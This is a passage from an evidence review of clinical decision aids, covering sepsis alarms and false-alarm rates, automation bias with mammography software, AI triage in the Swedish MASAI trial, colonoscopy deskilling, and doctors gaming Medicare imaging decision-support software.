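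Larger studies also favor alarms. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) reports a randomized trial in Thailand in which 68% of sepsis patients got antibiotics within an hour of arrival with a machine-learning alarm, compared with about 60% without it. Only three of the 11 studies in that review measured an alarm's effects on care as well as its accuracy. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with an alert system.

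The strongest evidence on deaths comes from a trial in Saudi Arabia. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi and colleagues, 2024) describes the introduction of an alarm in 45 wards in random order. Among about 60,000 patients, the adjusted risk of dying in the hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alarm. The alarm used a simple score based on three bedside measurements, so an alarm does not need to be sophisticated to help.

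### Why most alarms are false

These benefits came from systems whose alarms were mostly false. Suppose a detector raises an alarm for 80% of patients who have the condition (80% sensitivity) and raises no alarm for 90% of patients who don't (90% specificity). The table shows what happens when it screens 10,000 patients.

| | 7 in 100 have the condition | 1 in 1,000 has it |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 700 | 10 |
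| True alarms | 560 | 8 |
| Missed cases | 140 | 2 |
| False alarms | 930 | 999 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 38% | 0.8% |
| Alarms per real case found | 2.7 | 126 |

A detector's positive predictive value is the share of its alarms that are true. In the first column, it is 560 / (560 + 930). The detector is the same in both columns, but the true alarms fall from 560 to 8, while the false alarms hardly change because nearly all patients are healthy in either case.

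Better sensitivity would barely help with the rare condition. A detector that caught all ten cases would still raise 999 false alarms. Better specificity would help far more, but a detector with 99% specificity would still raise about 100 false alarms for 8 true ones. Specificity would have to exceed 99.9% for half the alarms to be true.

The four health systems that Wong, Currey and colleagues studied show the same effect. Epic's new model was more accurate at MetroHealth than at Oregon Health & Science University, with an area under the curve of 0.92 against 0.85 and a specificity of 96% against 88%. Yet only 20% of its alarms were true at MetroHealth, against 26% in Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common among MetroHealth's patients. The time limit has a similar effect. Far fewer patients develop sepsis in the next four hours than at some point in their stay, so staff would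 have to check 24 to 69 alarms for each case within four hours, but only 4 to 8 for each case at any point in the stay.

People find it hard to judge how likely an alarm is to be correct. von Felten and colleagues cite research in which physicians, asked how likely a patient with a positive test was to have the disease, gave the test's sensitivity instead. A doctor who made this mistake with the detector in the table would think an alarm had an 80% chance of being correct, when the actual chance is 38% or 0.8%.

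### When it makes sense to ignore an alarm

Experience soon corrects that belief, and may overcorrect it. With the rare condition, a nurse who checks 100 alarms has a 45% chance of never seeing a true one. If each check takes ten minutes, she spends about 21 hours away from other patients for every case she finds. With the common condition, she would spend 27 minutes per case. If she starts ignoring the rare-condition alarms, this might be called alert fatigue, but she may simply have estimated their value correctly.

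Whether she should ignore it depends on how bad a miss is compared with a needless response. Acting on every alarm for the rare condition means 999 needless responses to catch 8 cases, so it is worthwhile only if missing a case is at least 125 times as bad as responding needlessly. For the common condition, the figure is only 1.7 times. Sepsis can kill, and an extra blood test does little harm, so a hospital may accept many needless responses for each case it catches. Needless responses are harder to accept when the response is itself dangerous, as it can be with warnings of rare events in foreign policy.

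Ignoring the alarm altogether still wastes information. In both columns of the table, an alarm multiplies the odds that the patient has the condition by eight. Odds of 1 to 999 rise only to 8 to 999, but that may justify a quick look at the patient where a full workup is not worthwhile. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend something similar for Epic's model, in which nurses or a team meeting sort the alarms before anyone starts treatment. They also suggest silencing repeat alarms for eight hours, which reduces interruptions but does not make any single alarm more likely to be true.

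A habit of ignoring alarms is also hard to correct, because someone who dismisses an alarm without checking may never learn that it was right. Some clinicians Henry and colleagues interviewed said that seeing a patient develop sepsis after a dismissed alert would persuade them to act on warnings before symptoms appeared.

### Experiments with misleading predictions

Von Felten and colleagues tested what happens when a program raises too many alarms for a rare disease. Each lay participant diagnosed 60 fictitious patients with the help of one program and 60 with another. The researchers had trained one program on equal numbers of colds, influenza and dengue fever, and the other mostly on dengue, so it diagnosed dengue far too often. They chose the cases so that each program was right half the time.

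With the balanced program, participants who were wrong at first switched to correct advice 55% of the time, and those who were right at first rejected wrong advice 58% of the time. With the program that overdiagnosed dengue, they switched to correct advice 12% of the time and rejected wrong advice 75% of the time. Participants had largely stopped following the advice, even when it was right, and they followed wrong advice more often (25% of the time) than correct advice.

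The researchers think people noticed the program's bias and lost confidence in it. But they had also told participants that dengue was very rare in Europe, while even the balanced set of cases contained the three diseases in equal proportions. A participant who took that rarity into account would have rejected correct dengue advice, and the measure would have counted this sensible decision as under-reliance.

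The participants rejected most of the biased program's corrections but still picked up its bias toward dengue. As they worked with it, they diagnosed dengue more and more often, even in their initial answers, before they saw its advice.

Nurses and nursing students made the opposite mistake in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025). In the study, 450 students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about the patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, with notes highlighting relevant data, or with both.

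Participants were scored on how much more concern they showed for patients who had an emergency than for those who did not. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that they did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. A fall of 100% means that they no longer distinguished emergencies from other cases, and a larger fall means that they showed more concern for patients without an emergency than for those with one. Nurses handled some of the cases with misleading predictions easily on their own. Adding the highlighted data to the prediction made no significant difference, although it gave participants something to check the prediction against.

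These results cover only the best and worst predictions, so they do not show whether the system would help on average. If good and bad predictions had effects of this size and all cases mattered equally, the AI would do net harm once it misled nurses in somewhere between 31% and 41% of cases. The study included only a dozen licensed nurses, so it provides much more evidence about students than about experienced staff.

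The participants had no history of false alarms from this system, and ten cases gave them little chance to learn when to doubt it. The staff who acknowledged 13% of Epic's alarms were working with a system known for false ones. Hospital staff might therefore rely too much on a new alarm at first and too little later, though none of these studies followed the same staff long enough to find out.

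## Computer aids for reading mammograms and colonoscopies

Software that marks suspicious spots on a scan can mislead a doctor even when it marks nothing, because the doctor may take an unmarked image as a sign that the patient is healthy. Researchers have studied this error most closely in breast screening, where a radiologist looks at X-ray images of the breasts (mammograms) and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Hospitals have used two generations of software for this task. The older one did little good, but the newer one helped radiologists find more cancers with far less reading.

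### Marks on nearly every mammogram

Computer-aided detection marks possible signs of cancer on a mammogram, such as dense masses and specks of calcium. The radiologist is supposed to read the image first, then check the marks, then decide. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) describes a leading product, the R2 ImageChecker, which marked about 90% of cancers but placed an average of two marks on each case. Screening a thousand women finds about five cancers, but the radiologist would see about 2,000 marks, nearly all of them false.

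The FDA approved computer-aided detection for mammograms in 1998. In 2002 Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, started paying more for mammograms read with it, and its use spread fast. By 2015 American clinics used it for most screening mammograms, at a cost of over $400 million a year, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and Buist, 2015).

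By then there was already evidence against it. *Influence of computer-aided detection on performance of screening mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007) followed 43 American facilities from 1998 to 2002, seven of which adopted the software. At those seven, specificity (the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared) fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by 19.7%. Sensitivity (the share of cancers that radiologists caught) rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but the rise could have been due to chance, and the number of cancers found per thousand mammograms hardly changed.

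Seven facilities is a small number, and another large study had more favorable results. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* reports that Gromet's group found higher sensitivity when a single radiologist used the software, with only a small increase in recalls.

Lehman and colleagues' larger study used digital images and covered more than 625,000 mammograms read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities, according to Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015). Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, which is no real difference, and specificity was about the same. Radiologists who read mammograms both ways caught a smaller share of cancers with the software, according to England and Jiang's *Computer-aided detection not associated with improved accuracy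 in digital screening mammography* (2015). That comparison is stronger evidence because the same radiologists were in both groups, although the mammograms were not assigned at random. In *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, Fenton called on Congress to stop Medicare payments for the software.

### Cancers that the software left unmarked

Alberdi and colleagues investigated why extra information might fail to help, or even do harm. They started from a British trial in which 50 radiologists and other trained readers had judged 180 cases both with and without the ImageChecker. On average, the software made no difference. But it had failed to correctly mark only about 16 of the 60 cancers, too few to show what readers do when it fails.

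So the researchers put together a new set of 60 cases. Thirty were cancers, and the software had missed 20 of these, leaving nine unmarked and marking eleven only in the wrong place. Twenty readers from the British trial judged the cases with the software's output. Their results were so poor that the researchers asked 19 other readers to judge the same cases without the output, to check whether the cancers were just hard to see.

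| What the software did with the cancer | Recalled by readers with the software | Recalled by readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked it correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other places | 53% | 66% |
| Left the case unmarked | 21% | 46% |

The cancers that the software did not mark were hard to detect, since readers without the software missed more than half of them. Readers with the software missed nearly four in five. Six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram, but even with those excluded, readers with the software found only 33% of the unmarked cancers, compared with 54% for readers without it.

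These are errors of omission. Some readers may have stopped searching too early. Others may have seen something doubtful and dismissed it because the software had not marked it. That would mean using the software to diagnose, which its makers had not designed it to do. Alberdi and colleagues think both happened, but their data can't distinguish between the two.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The two groups were made up of different readers, and the researchers could not assign them at random because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. Readers with the software also recalled fewer of the cancers that it had marked correctly, and fewer healthy women, so they may have been somewhat stricter about recalling anyone. If that strictness accounts for the nine-point gap on correctly marked cancers, the missing marks could account for about 16 points of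 the 25-point gap on unmarked cancers.

The readers also may not have been careless. In each 60-case set of the earlier trial, the software had left one or two cancers and six to eleven healthy cases unmarked, so the readers had learned that an unmarked case was probably healthy. Nobody told them that the new set had nine cancers among its 27 unmarked cases. Cancer is far rarer in real screening, so a missing mark there would be even better evidence that a case is healthy. Readers who relied on it would still miss some cancers, but many of those misses would not count as bad reliance under Guo and colleagues' approach.

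The readers did not notice the change. Only ten of the 20 filled in the questionnaire afterwards. Four of those thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, although it had missed about twice as many. Five said its marks were more useful than in the earlier trial because fewer of them were distracting.

### Stronger and weaker readers

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) report in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* that the average result of the British trial hid differences between readers. They scored each of the 50 readers by the share of cancers the reader recalled without the software minus the share of healthy women the reader recalled. A perfect reader would score 1, and someone recalling women at random would score 0. They also classed a cancer as difficult if at least half the readers had missed it unaided.

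The software correctly marked 37 of the 45 easy cancers but only four of the 15 difficult ones. When using it, the 44 weaker readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the easy cancers, or less than one extra cancer each. The six strongest readers recalled 14.5 points fewer of the difficult cancers, or about two fewer each. The software therefore helped mostly with cancers that readers were likely to find anyway, and the strongest readers were most at risk of trusting it and missing difficult cancers they would otherwise have found.

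This pattern is plausible, but I would not put much weight on the size of the loss.

 

The researchers chose the cutoffs between groups after seeing the results, and the top group had only six people. People picked for high scores on one occasion also tend to do worse on the next, whatever aid they have. Povyakalo and colleagues argue that this had little influence, because readers' overall scores were only weakly related to how many cancers they caught. But without the aid, the six recalled 40% of the difficult cancers and the others 29%. A fall of 14.5 points puts the six slightly below the others, so some of the fall may have occurred because they were lucky in their unaided readings.

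Experience protected radiologists more in a German experiment with an aid that gave explicit judgments. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a finding is. Each image came with a grade supposedly suggested by AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose the right grade 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%.

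The two findings are compatible. Povyakalo and colleagues measured skill on the test itself, while Dratsch and colleagues measured experience. The errors also differed. An experienced radiologist can check a wrong grade against the image, whereas a missing mark gives no specific claim to check. But even the most experienced group in the German study lost more than a third of its accuracy, so seniority is weak protection against an aid that gives a definite but wrong answer.

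### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

Newer software learns from large collections of images. The main evidence on it comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, an AI system called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*).

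Radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots but kept the marks hidden, and radiologists were told to turn them on only after reading the image themselves. For the riskiest 1% of mammograms, they were told to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Most designers try to suppress automation bias, but the MASAI team tried to use it, as Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. Knowing that cancer is rare among mammograms with low scores should make radiologists slower to recall healthy women, and knowing that it is common among those with high scores should make them look harder.

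| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled without having cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers that appeared later (interval cancers) | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The most important test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after screening has found nothing, either between two rounds or within two years of the last one. These include the cancers that radiologists overlooked. If low scores had made radiologists less careful and led them to miss cancers, as the absence of marks seems to have done in the British experiment, interval cancers should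 have risen.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without. The plausible effect of AI ranges from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, which just meets the trial's requirement of ruling out an increase of more than 20%. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases," but the difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance.

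Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared later. Because the two groups were random halves of the same population, they should have had about the same number of cancers. This implies that roughly 65 of the extra cancers would otherwise have stayed hidden for at least the length of the follow-up. Some were presumably dangerous cancers caught a round early, which is the purpose of screening, but others may never have harmed the woman. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which is reassuring, but the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade. Results from the next screening round should help to show how many of the extra cancers were dangerous.

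The radiologists still used their own judgment. Lång and colleagues reported results for the first 80,000 women. The software flagged 490 mammograms as being in the riskiest 1%. Radiologists recalled only 189 of these women, despite the instruction, and 136 of the 189 had cancer. They also recalled 259 women with scores of 1 to 7, some because the woman had reported a lump, and found six cancers.

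Lång and colleagues warned that over-reliance might grow once radiologists believed the AI was safe. The trial has shown no sign of this so far. Subtracting the early results from the final ones leaves about 26,000 women screened later. Among them, radiologists found 94 cancers with AI and 59 without, a bigger gap than in the early results, with almost equal numbers of false alarms. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to use the software and trusted it more as they saw it proved right, though the gap grew by a small enough amount to be chance. Unlike the readers in the British experiment, however, these radiologists learned what happened to the women they recalled.

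The trial used one reading center, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists, so other programs may not get the same results.

### Better software or a different job?

The older software marked mammograms that radiologists would have read anyway. Transpara's score also determined how many radiologists read each one. The workload fell almost automatically as a result, because 93% of the women had a score that called for one reader instead of two. The same reduction would not occur in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram.

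A British trial had already tested the older software in a similar role. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) compared one reader using computer-aided detection with two readers without it, among 31,057 women. Of 227 cancers in the main comparison, the single reader with the software found 198 and the pair found 199. The single reader recalled slightly more women, 3.9% compared with 3.4%. So software that added nothing to American screening seemed able to replace a second reader. But the trial did not test a single reader without software, who might have done nearly as well. Lång and colleagues cite an estimate that a second reader finds only 0.44 extra cancers per thousand women.

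That estimate also allows a rough calculation of what the new software contributed. No woman in MASAI's AI group was due to have more human readers than she would have had in the other group, so additional reading cannot explain the extra cancers found. Detection rose by 1.4 per thousand even though most women lost their second reader. If losing that reader lowered detection by up to 0.44 per thousand, the software's scores and marks, and the closer attention they prompted, raised it by 1.4 to 1.8 per thousand.

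Newer software has also raised detection when radiologists work much as they did before. Hernström and colleagues describe a Spanish study in which two radiologists still read every mammogram, but with AI support. The radiologists found 8.1 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.7 in an earlier group whose mammograms were read without AI, and recalled slightly more women. The comparison was not randomized, but it suggests that much of the gain in detection comes from better software rather than from the new division of labor.

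The job given to the AI still matters. Studies in Sweden and Hungary used AI more like an independent reader, which could flag cases for a meeting of radiologists. This raised cancer detection by only 4% to 5% compared with ordinary double reading. Hernström and colleagues think MASAI's larger gain may come from showing radiologists the AI's scores and marks while they read, though they also note that the studies used different software. In Germany, radiologists who judged a mammogram normal received a warning if the AI had rated it highly suspicious. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) reports that 17.6% more cancers were detected per woman screened with AI than without, although radiologists chose when to use it.

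The older software could not have done Transpara's job either. In the first British trial it marked roughly 70% to 85% of the healthy cases, so it could not have identified a large group of women who needed less attention. Transpara gave three-quarters of the women scores of 1 to 7, and radiologists found cancer in only one in 5,000 of that group. The new division of labor depended on software accurate enough to make a low score informative. No trial has compared the same AI in both roles, so the effects of the better software and the new division of labor cannot be separated more exactly.

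### Colonoscopy after the aid is switched off

People who use an aid may become worse at working without it, even if the aid works. This is called deskilling, and the most widely discussed evidence for it comes from colonoscopy. During a colonoscopy, the doctor inspects the bowel through a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software analyzes the same video and draws a box around anything that might be an adenoma.

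Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced such software at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used AI. The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Across 1,443 of these colonoscopies by 19 doctors, the share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning.

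A fall of six points is large, and all the doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. But this was a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed around the end of 2021 could have caused the fall. For example, the centers performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, and busier doctors may look less carefully.

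The colonoscopies with AI are also a problem for the deskilling explanation. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, compared with 22.4% of those without AI in the same months and 28.4% before AI was introduced. If the software helps, as randomized trials had found, detection with it should have been above the old level. Either the doctors' skills had declined more than the software could make up for, or the patients or working conditions had become less favorable. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations.

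A Norwegian trial has since tested how doctors perform after they stop using the software. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI, with AI and after its removal. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimeters rose from 31.9% before AI to 39.5% with it, and was 36.3% afterwards. Among the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after AI than before it.

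This is evidence against lasting deskilling, but it does not refute the Polish result. The experienced Norwegian doctors got no measurable benefit from the software, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were using the software on some days and not others, while the Norwegian doctors had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the software is gone. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the software was on. A doctor who carried that habit into an unaided examination would miss more without having lost any skill. For officials, too, having a tool fail on a day when they expected to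 use it may be more dangerous than having given it up months earlier.

Other studies suggest that AI does not cause deskilling, but their evidence is weaker. Pedersen and colleagues describe research by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection held steady in the three years after AI was introduced. Over that time, though, doctors may have improved for other reasons, which could have hidden a loss of skill. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it, but they studied only six doctors.

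## Rules that made doctors consult software before ordering scans

Drug alerts, sepsis alarms and image-reading aids work mostly from data already in the patient's record or scan. A doctor can ignore their output but has little control over what goes in. Other programs ask the doctor why a test is needed and then judge the answer. A doctor who wants the test can get approval by changing the answer instead of overriding the program. This is gaming, which means entering false or selective information to get the result the user wants.

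In 2014 the US Congress passed a law requiring doctors to consult clinical decision support software before ordering advanced scans for Medicare patients. The requirement never took full effect, but doctors had already used such software in a two-year trial, and some described how they got around it.

### What the law required

The Protecting Access to Medicare Act of 2014 applied to CT, MRI and similar scans of outpatients, including those in emergency departments. The *Appropriate Use Criteria Program* web page of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, explains the procedure. When ordering a scan, the doctor or a staff member had to consult approved software about the patient's condition. The software then reported that the order met the criteria for appropriate use, that it did not, or that no criteria applied.

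According to a summary by the American College of Radiology, Medicare would have refused to pay for a scan if the claim lacked information about the ordering doctor's consultation of the software. A doctor who consulted the software could still order a scan that failed the criteria. Whoever performed the scan submitted the claim, so a radiologist could have lost a fee because another doctor had skipped the software.

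Doctors who ordered scans had a different reason to care, because Medicare planned to identify those with unusual ordering patterns and make them get permission before ordering. It never published a method for identifying them, but a doctor who expected this would have had a reason to keep a good record, either by making better choices about scans or by entering better reasons for them.

### The trial run

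Congress had ordered a trial of the idea in 2008, as an alternative to making doctors ask permission for scans. The trial started in October 2011 and covered 12 common scans, such as CT of the brain and MRI of the lower back. CMS's *Medicare Imaging Demonstration Evaluation Report to Congress* describes two designs for the software. In one, the doctor picked the patient's characteristics and the reason for the scan from lists. In the other, the doctor answered a series of questions. Both looked for a matching guideline from a medical society and scored the order from 1 to 9, with 1 to 3 meaning inappropriate, 4 to 6 uncertain and 7 to 9 appropriate.

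For the first six months, the software hid its scores, which gave the evaluators a baseline. For the next 18 months, it showed doctors the scores immediately and sometimes suggested a better scan. Doctors could still place an inappropriate order by confirming it, and they lost no money by doing so.

The software could rate only 48,881 (35%) of the 139,757 orders placed by 3,916 physicians, according to *Medicare Imaging Demonstration Final Evaluation Report to Congress* (Timbie, Hussey and colleagues, 2014), the research organization RAND's evaluation for CMS. The contractor that designed the trial had expected it to rate between 53% and 89%. The evaluators expected the share to rise as doctors got used to the software, but it fell from 37.3% in the baseline period to 34.5% afterwards.

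Some orders went unrated because no guideline existed, and others because the doctor's entries did not match an existing guideline closely enough for the software to find it. The unrated share varied more than threefold between groups of practices, although all of them had loaded the same guidelines. Differences in software design and in the mix of specialists could both explain this. Doctors estimated that ordering a scan took 7.2 minutes with the software, up from 3.9 minutes before the trial, and often the software showed only a message that guidelines did not cover the order.

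Among the orders that the software did rate, the share rated appropriate rose in all but one group. Across groups, it ranged from 61.5% to 81.8% in the baseline period and from 75.1% to 83.9% once doctors saw the scores. RAND's *Use of Clinical Decision Support Tools Leads to Small Reduction in Inappropriate* (2015), a press release, quotes the lead author on a journal article about the trial, who called the increase "promising."

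CMS was more cautious, and I think rightly so.

In some groups, the share of all orders rated appropriate fell after the scores appeared, and the share with no rating grew. Among rated orders alone, the share rated appropriate rose in these same groups. That rise does not show that doctors were ordering more suitable scans, because the unrated orders could have been either appropriate or inappropriate.

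The number of scans is better evidence because it comes from payment claims, which do not depend on the reasons doctors entered. Timbie and colleagues compared 5,744 clinicians in the trial with 41,538 elsewhere. In five of the seven groups of practices, they found no clear effect on the number of scans. In the other two, doctors ordered about one fewer scan per hundred patients, but that result depended on how the evaluators handled some incomplete records. When the software rated an order inappropriate, doctors changed it only 4% to 8% of the time.

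The evaluators advised against extending the system to more Medicare patients until its problems were fixed. Congress passed the 2014 law before CMS reported the results to it.

### Why the requirement never took effect

The law set 2017 as the starting date. CMS began voluntary reporting in July 2018 and started a testing period in January 2020, during which it would not refuse any claims. It extended the testing period during the COVID-19 pandemic and later extended it indefinitely. CMS paused the program in November 2023 and withdrew the regulations from January 1, 2024. Its web page, last updated in March 2026, still gives no date for restarting the program.

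In the final rule, as quoted by the ACR, CMS called the law's demand for real-time reporting on payment claims "an insurmountable barrier." It did not blame gaming or poor advice. Cardiovascular Business reports that the American Society of Nuclear Cardiology had lobbied against the consultation requirement for almost nine years and welcomed the withdrawal of "an unneeded burden."

The penalties never applied, so nobody could observe how doctors would have behaved under them. The evidence on gaming comes from the earlier trial, in which doctors could override the software freely and so had less to gain from entering a false reason for a scan than they would have under the full program.

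### How a false reason produces a good record

Gaming can begin when a doctor enters the real reason for a scan, gets a poor rating, and then gets a better one by entering a different reason. CMS notes that users might learn that a certain combination of entries always produces an appropriate rating and enter it from then on. The doctor then no longer sees poor ratings, and neither does anyone who reviews the doctor's orders.

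A general practitioner in one of RAND's focus groups said that people "learned what box could be checked to get the test" and checked it "whether it was a truthful answer or not."

Suppose doctors order 1,000 scans, and the software would rate 700 appropriate and 300 inappropriate if the doctors entered their real reasons. If they enter a false but acceptable reason for 100 of the 300, the share rated appropriate rises from 70% to 80%, even though every patient gets the same scan. In the trial, the group of practices that started at 61.5% must have gained at least 13.6 points, since no group ended below 75.1%. A gain of that size could come from better orders, false reasons, or doctors learning to describe their patients in terms the software recognized.

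The other results don't show whether doctors learned the guidelines or only which boxes to tick. The number of scans stayed stable, which would happen if doctors gamed the software, but also if they switched to more suitable scans. The timing doesn't help much either. Timbie and colleagues found that among doctors whose share of inappropriate orders changed in the first 90 days of feedback, 62% improved, and that there was no further improvement in the next 90 days. Doctors could have learned either one that quickly.

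A few frank remarks in the focus groups, which had 97 participants, show that some doctors gamed the software by entering a reason other than their actual one. Nobody knows how common this was, because the software did not store the doctors' actual reasons, so the evaluators could not compare them with the reasons entered.

Even a count of false entries would not separate deliberate gaming from honest mistakes. Linkin and colleagues (2007) found that when clinicians phoned to request restricted antibiotics, inaccurate information was associated with inappropriate recommendations. A caller may have misread the chart or remembered it wrongly. Inaccurate information makes the advice worse whether or not the caller meant to mislead.

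False reasons for ordering scans distort the data more than careless overrides do. The eye doctor who always enters "Benefit outweighs risk" to dismiss a drug alert gives a useless explanation, but the log still records that he rejected the alert. A doctor who enters a false reason for a scan appears to agree with the guidelines, so the override rate falls and the hospital may conclude that its doctors now accept them. The radiologist may also see the false reason and look for the wrong problem.

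Doctors can also improve their records without entering anything false. Some general practitioners told RAND that they sent patients to a specialist rather than order a scan that might get a poor rating. One said the neurologists would then "get bagged with the utilization rather than you." This makes the first doctor's figures look better, though the patient may well get the same scan after an extra appointment.

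### When no truthful answer fits

Some false entries are defensible because the software offers no accurate option. A heart specialist in the trial complained that the form left out whether the patient could exercise, which matters in cardiology guidelines. One group of practices estimated that 20% to 30% of the software's guidelines conflicted with its own standards of care. A general practitioner remembered needing an immediate scan for a critically ill patient and spending minutes "trying to put in truthful answers" while more questions kept appearing.

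If that doctor had ticked the nearest acceptable box, the record would have been wrong, but the patient would have got the right scan sooner. This would have been a justified workaround because the doctor had no truthful way to get a scan the patient needed. A doctor who passes over an accurate option because it would lead to a poor rating is gaming the system, even if the scan later turns out to be useful.

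Another doctor in the trial disagreed with the software in a better way. The doctor thought a brain aneurysm was possible but unlikely in an elderly patient with heart disease. The software recommended a CT scan of the blood vessels, which the doctor agreed was the best test for an aneurysm but considered too hard on this patient's heart. The doctor confirmed the original order even though the software had rated it inappropriate. This kept the disagreement in the record, where someone revising the guideline could find it.

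Many cases are harder to classify. One general practitioner described rechecking the patient's symptoms and diagnosis code after a poor rating, and finding that a different code made the order appropriate. "It's not that I'm gaming," the doctor said, explaining that the aim was to find a more suitable code. That may be true, since several codes can fit the same patient. But rechecking the code only after a poor rating, and stopping as soon as the rating improves, biases the record even if every code is defensible. The doctor will correct the errors that count against the order and leave those that favor it.

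An option such as "none of these fits" would let doctors answer truthfully when nothing else on the menu applies, but it would also give them a quick way to avoid the question. One doctor in the trial, who was usually in a rush, admitted to choosing "the other" most of the time and called it "the cop-out." Designers could ask for an explanation whenever someone chooses it, but this makes the honest answer more work and a false one more tempting.

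Doctors in the trial estimated that an order took 6.0 minutes if they changed it in response to the software and 3.6 minutes if they did not. At some sites, changing an order meant closing the record and entering the patient's information again. The software also gave its rating only after the doctor had chosen a scan, and by then many doctors had made up their minds.

Doctors may be more likely to game software that they believe they cannot override, though the only evidence for this here is two remarks from one group of practices. The doctor who described people ticking untrue boxes belonged to the same group as a specialist who said there was no "back door" for ordering a scan that the software had rejected. According to Timbie and colleagues, all the programs in the trial let doctors confirm such an order, so the specialist may not have known about the option, or the local system may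 have blocked it.

But a rule can have a loophole without many doctors abusing it. In the Philadelphia hard-stop trial, doctors rarely used the pneumonia exemption, and some or all of those who did may have been telling the truth. Doctors had more reason to heed a warning about serious bleeding than a low score for a scan they considered necessary.

### Workarounds in older systems

Hospitals that test new software for a few months may miss how people later get around it. *A systematic review of clinicians' acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2025) sorted 67 papers on hospital systems by how long each system had been in use. Workarounds were a common theme only in studies of systems at least five years old. Some helped clinicians cope with poor design, while others could increase the risk of error. The review counts any way of coping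 with a system's limitations as a workaround, so it cannot show how many involved false information.

The review also cannot show that workarounds take five years to develop, because it mostly compared different systems at different ages rather than following the same ones over time. Eight of the 11 studies of the oldest systems were about medication, where workarounds may be more common or easier to notice. Within two years, doctors in the Medicare trial were already describing which boxes to tick.

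The review shows how little researchers know about long-term use. Twenty-eight of the 67 papers examined systems in their first six months, and none examined how new staff learned to use an existing system. A new doctor might learn from colleagues which answers get a scan approved and never find out what the software would have advised if given true answers.

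## Doctors advised by language models

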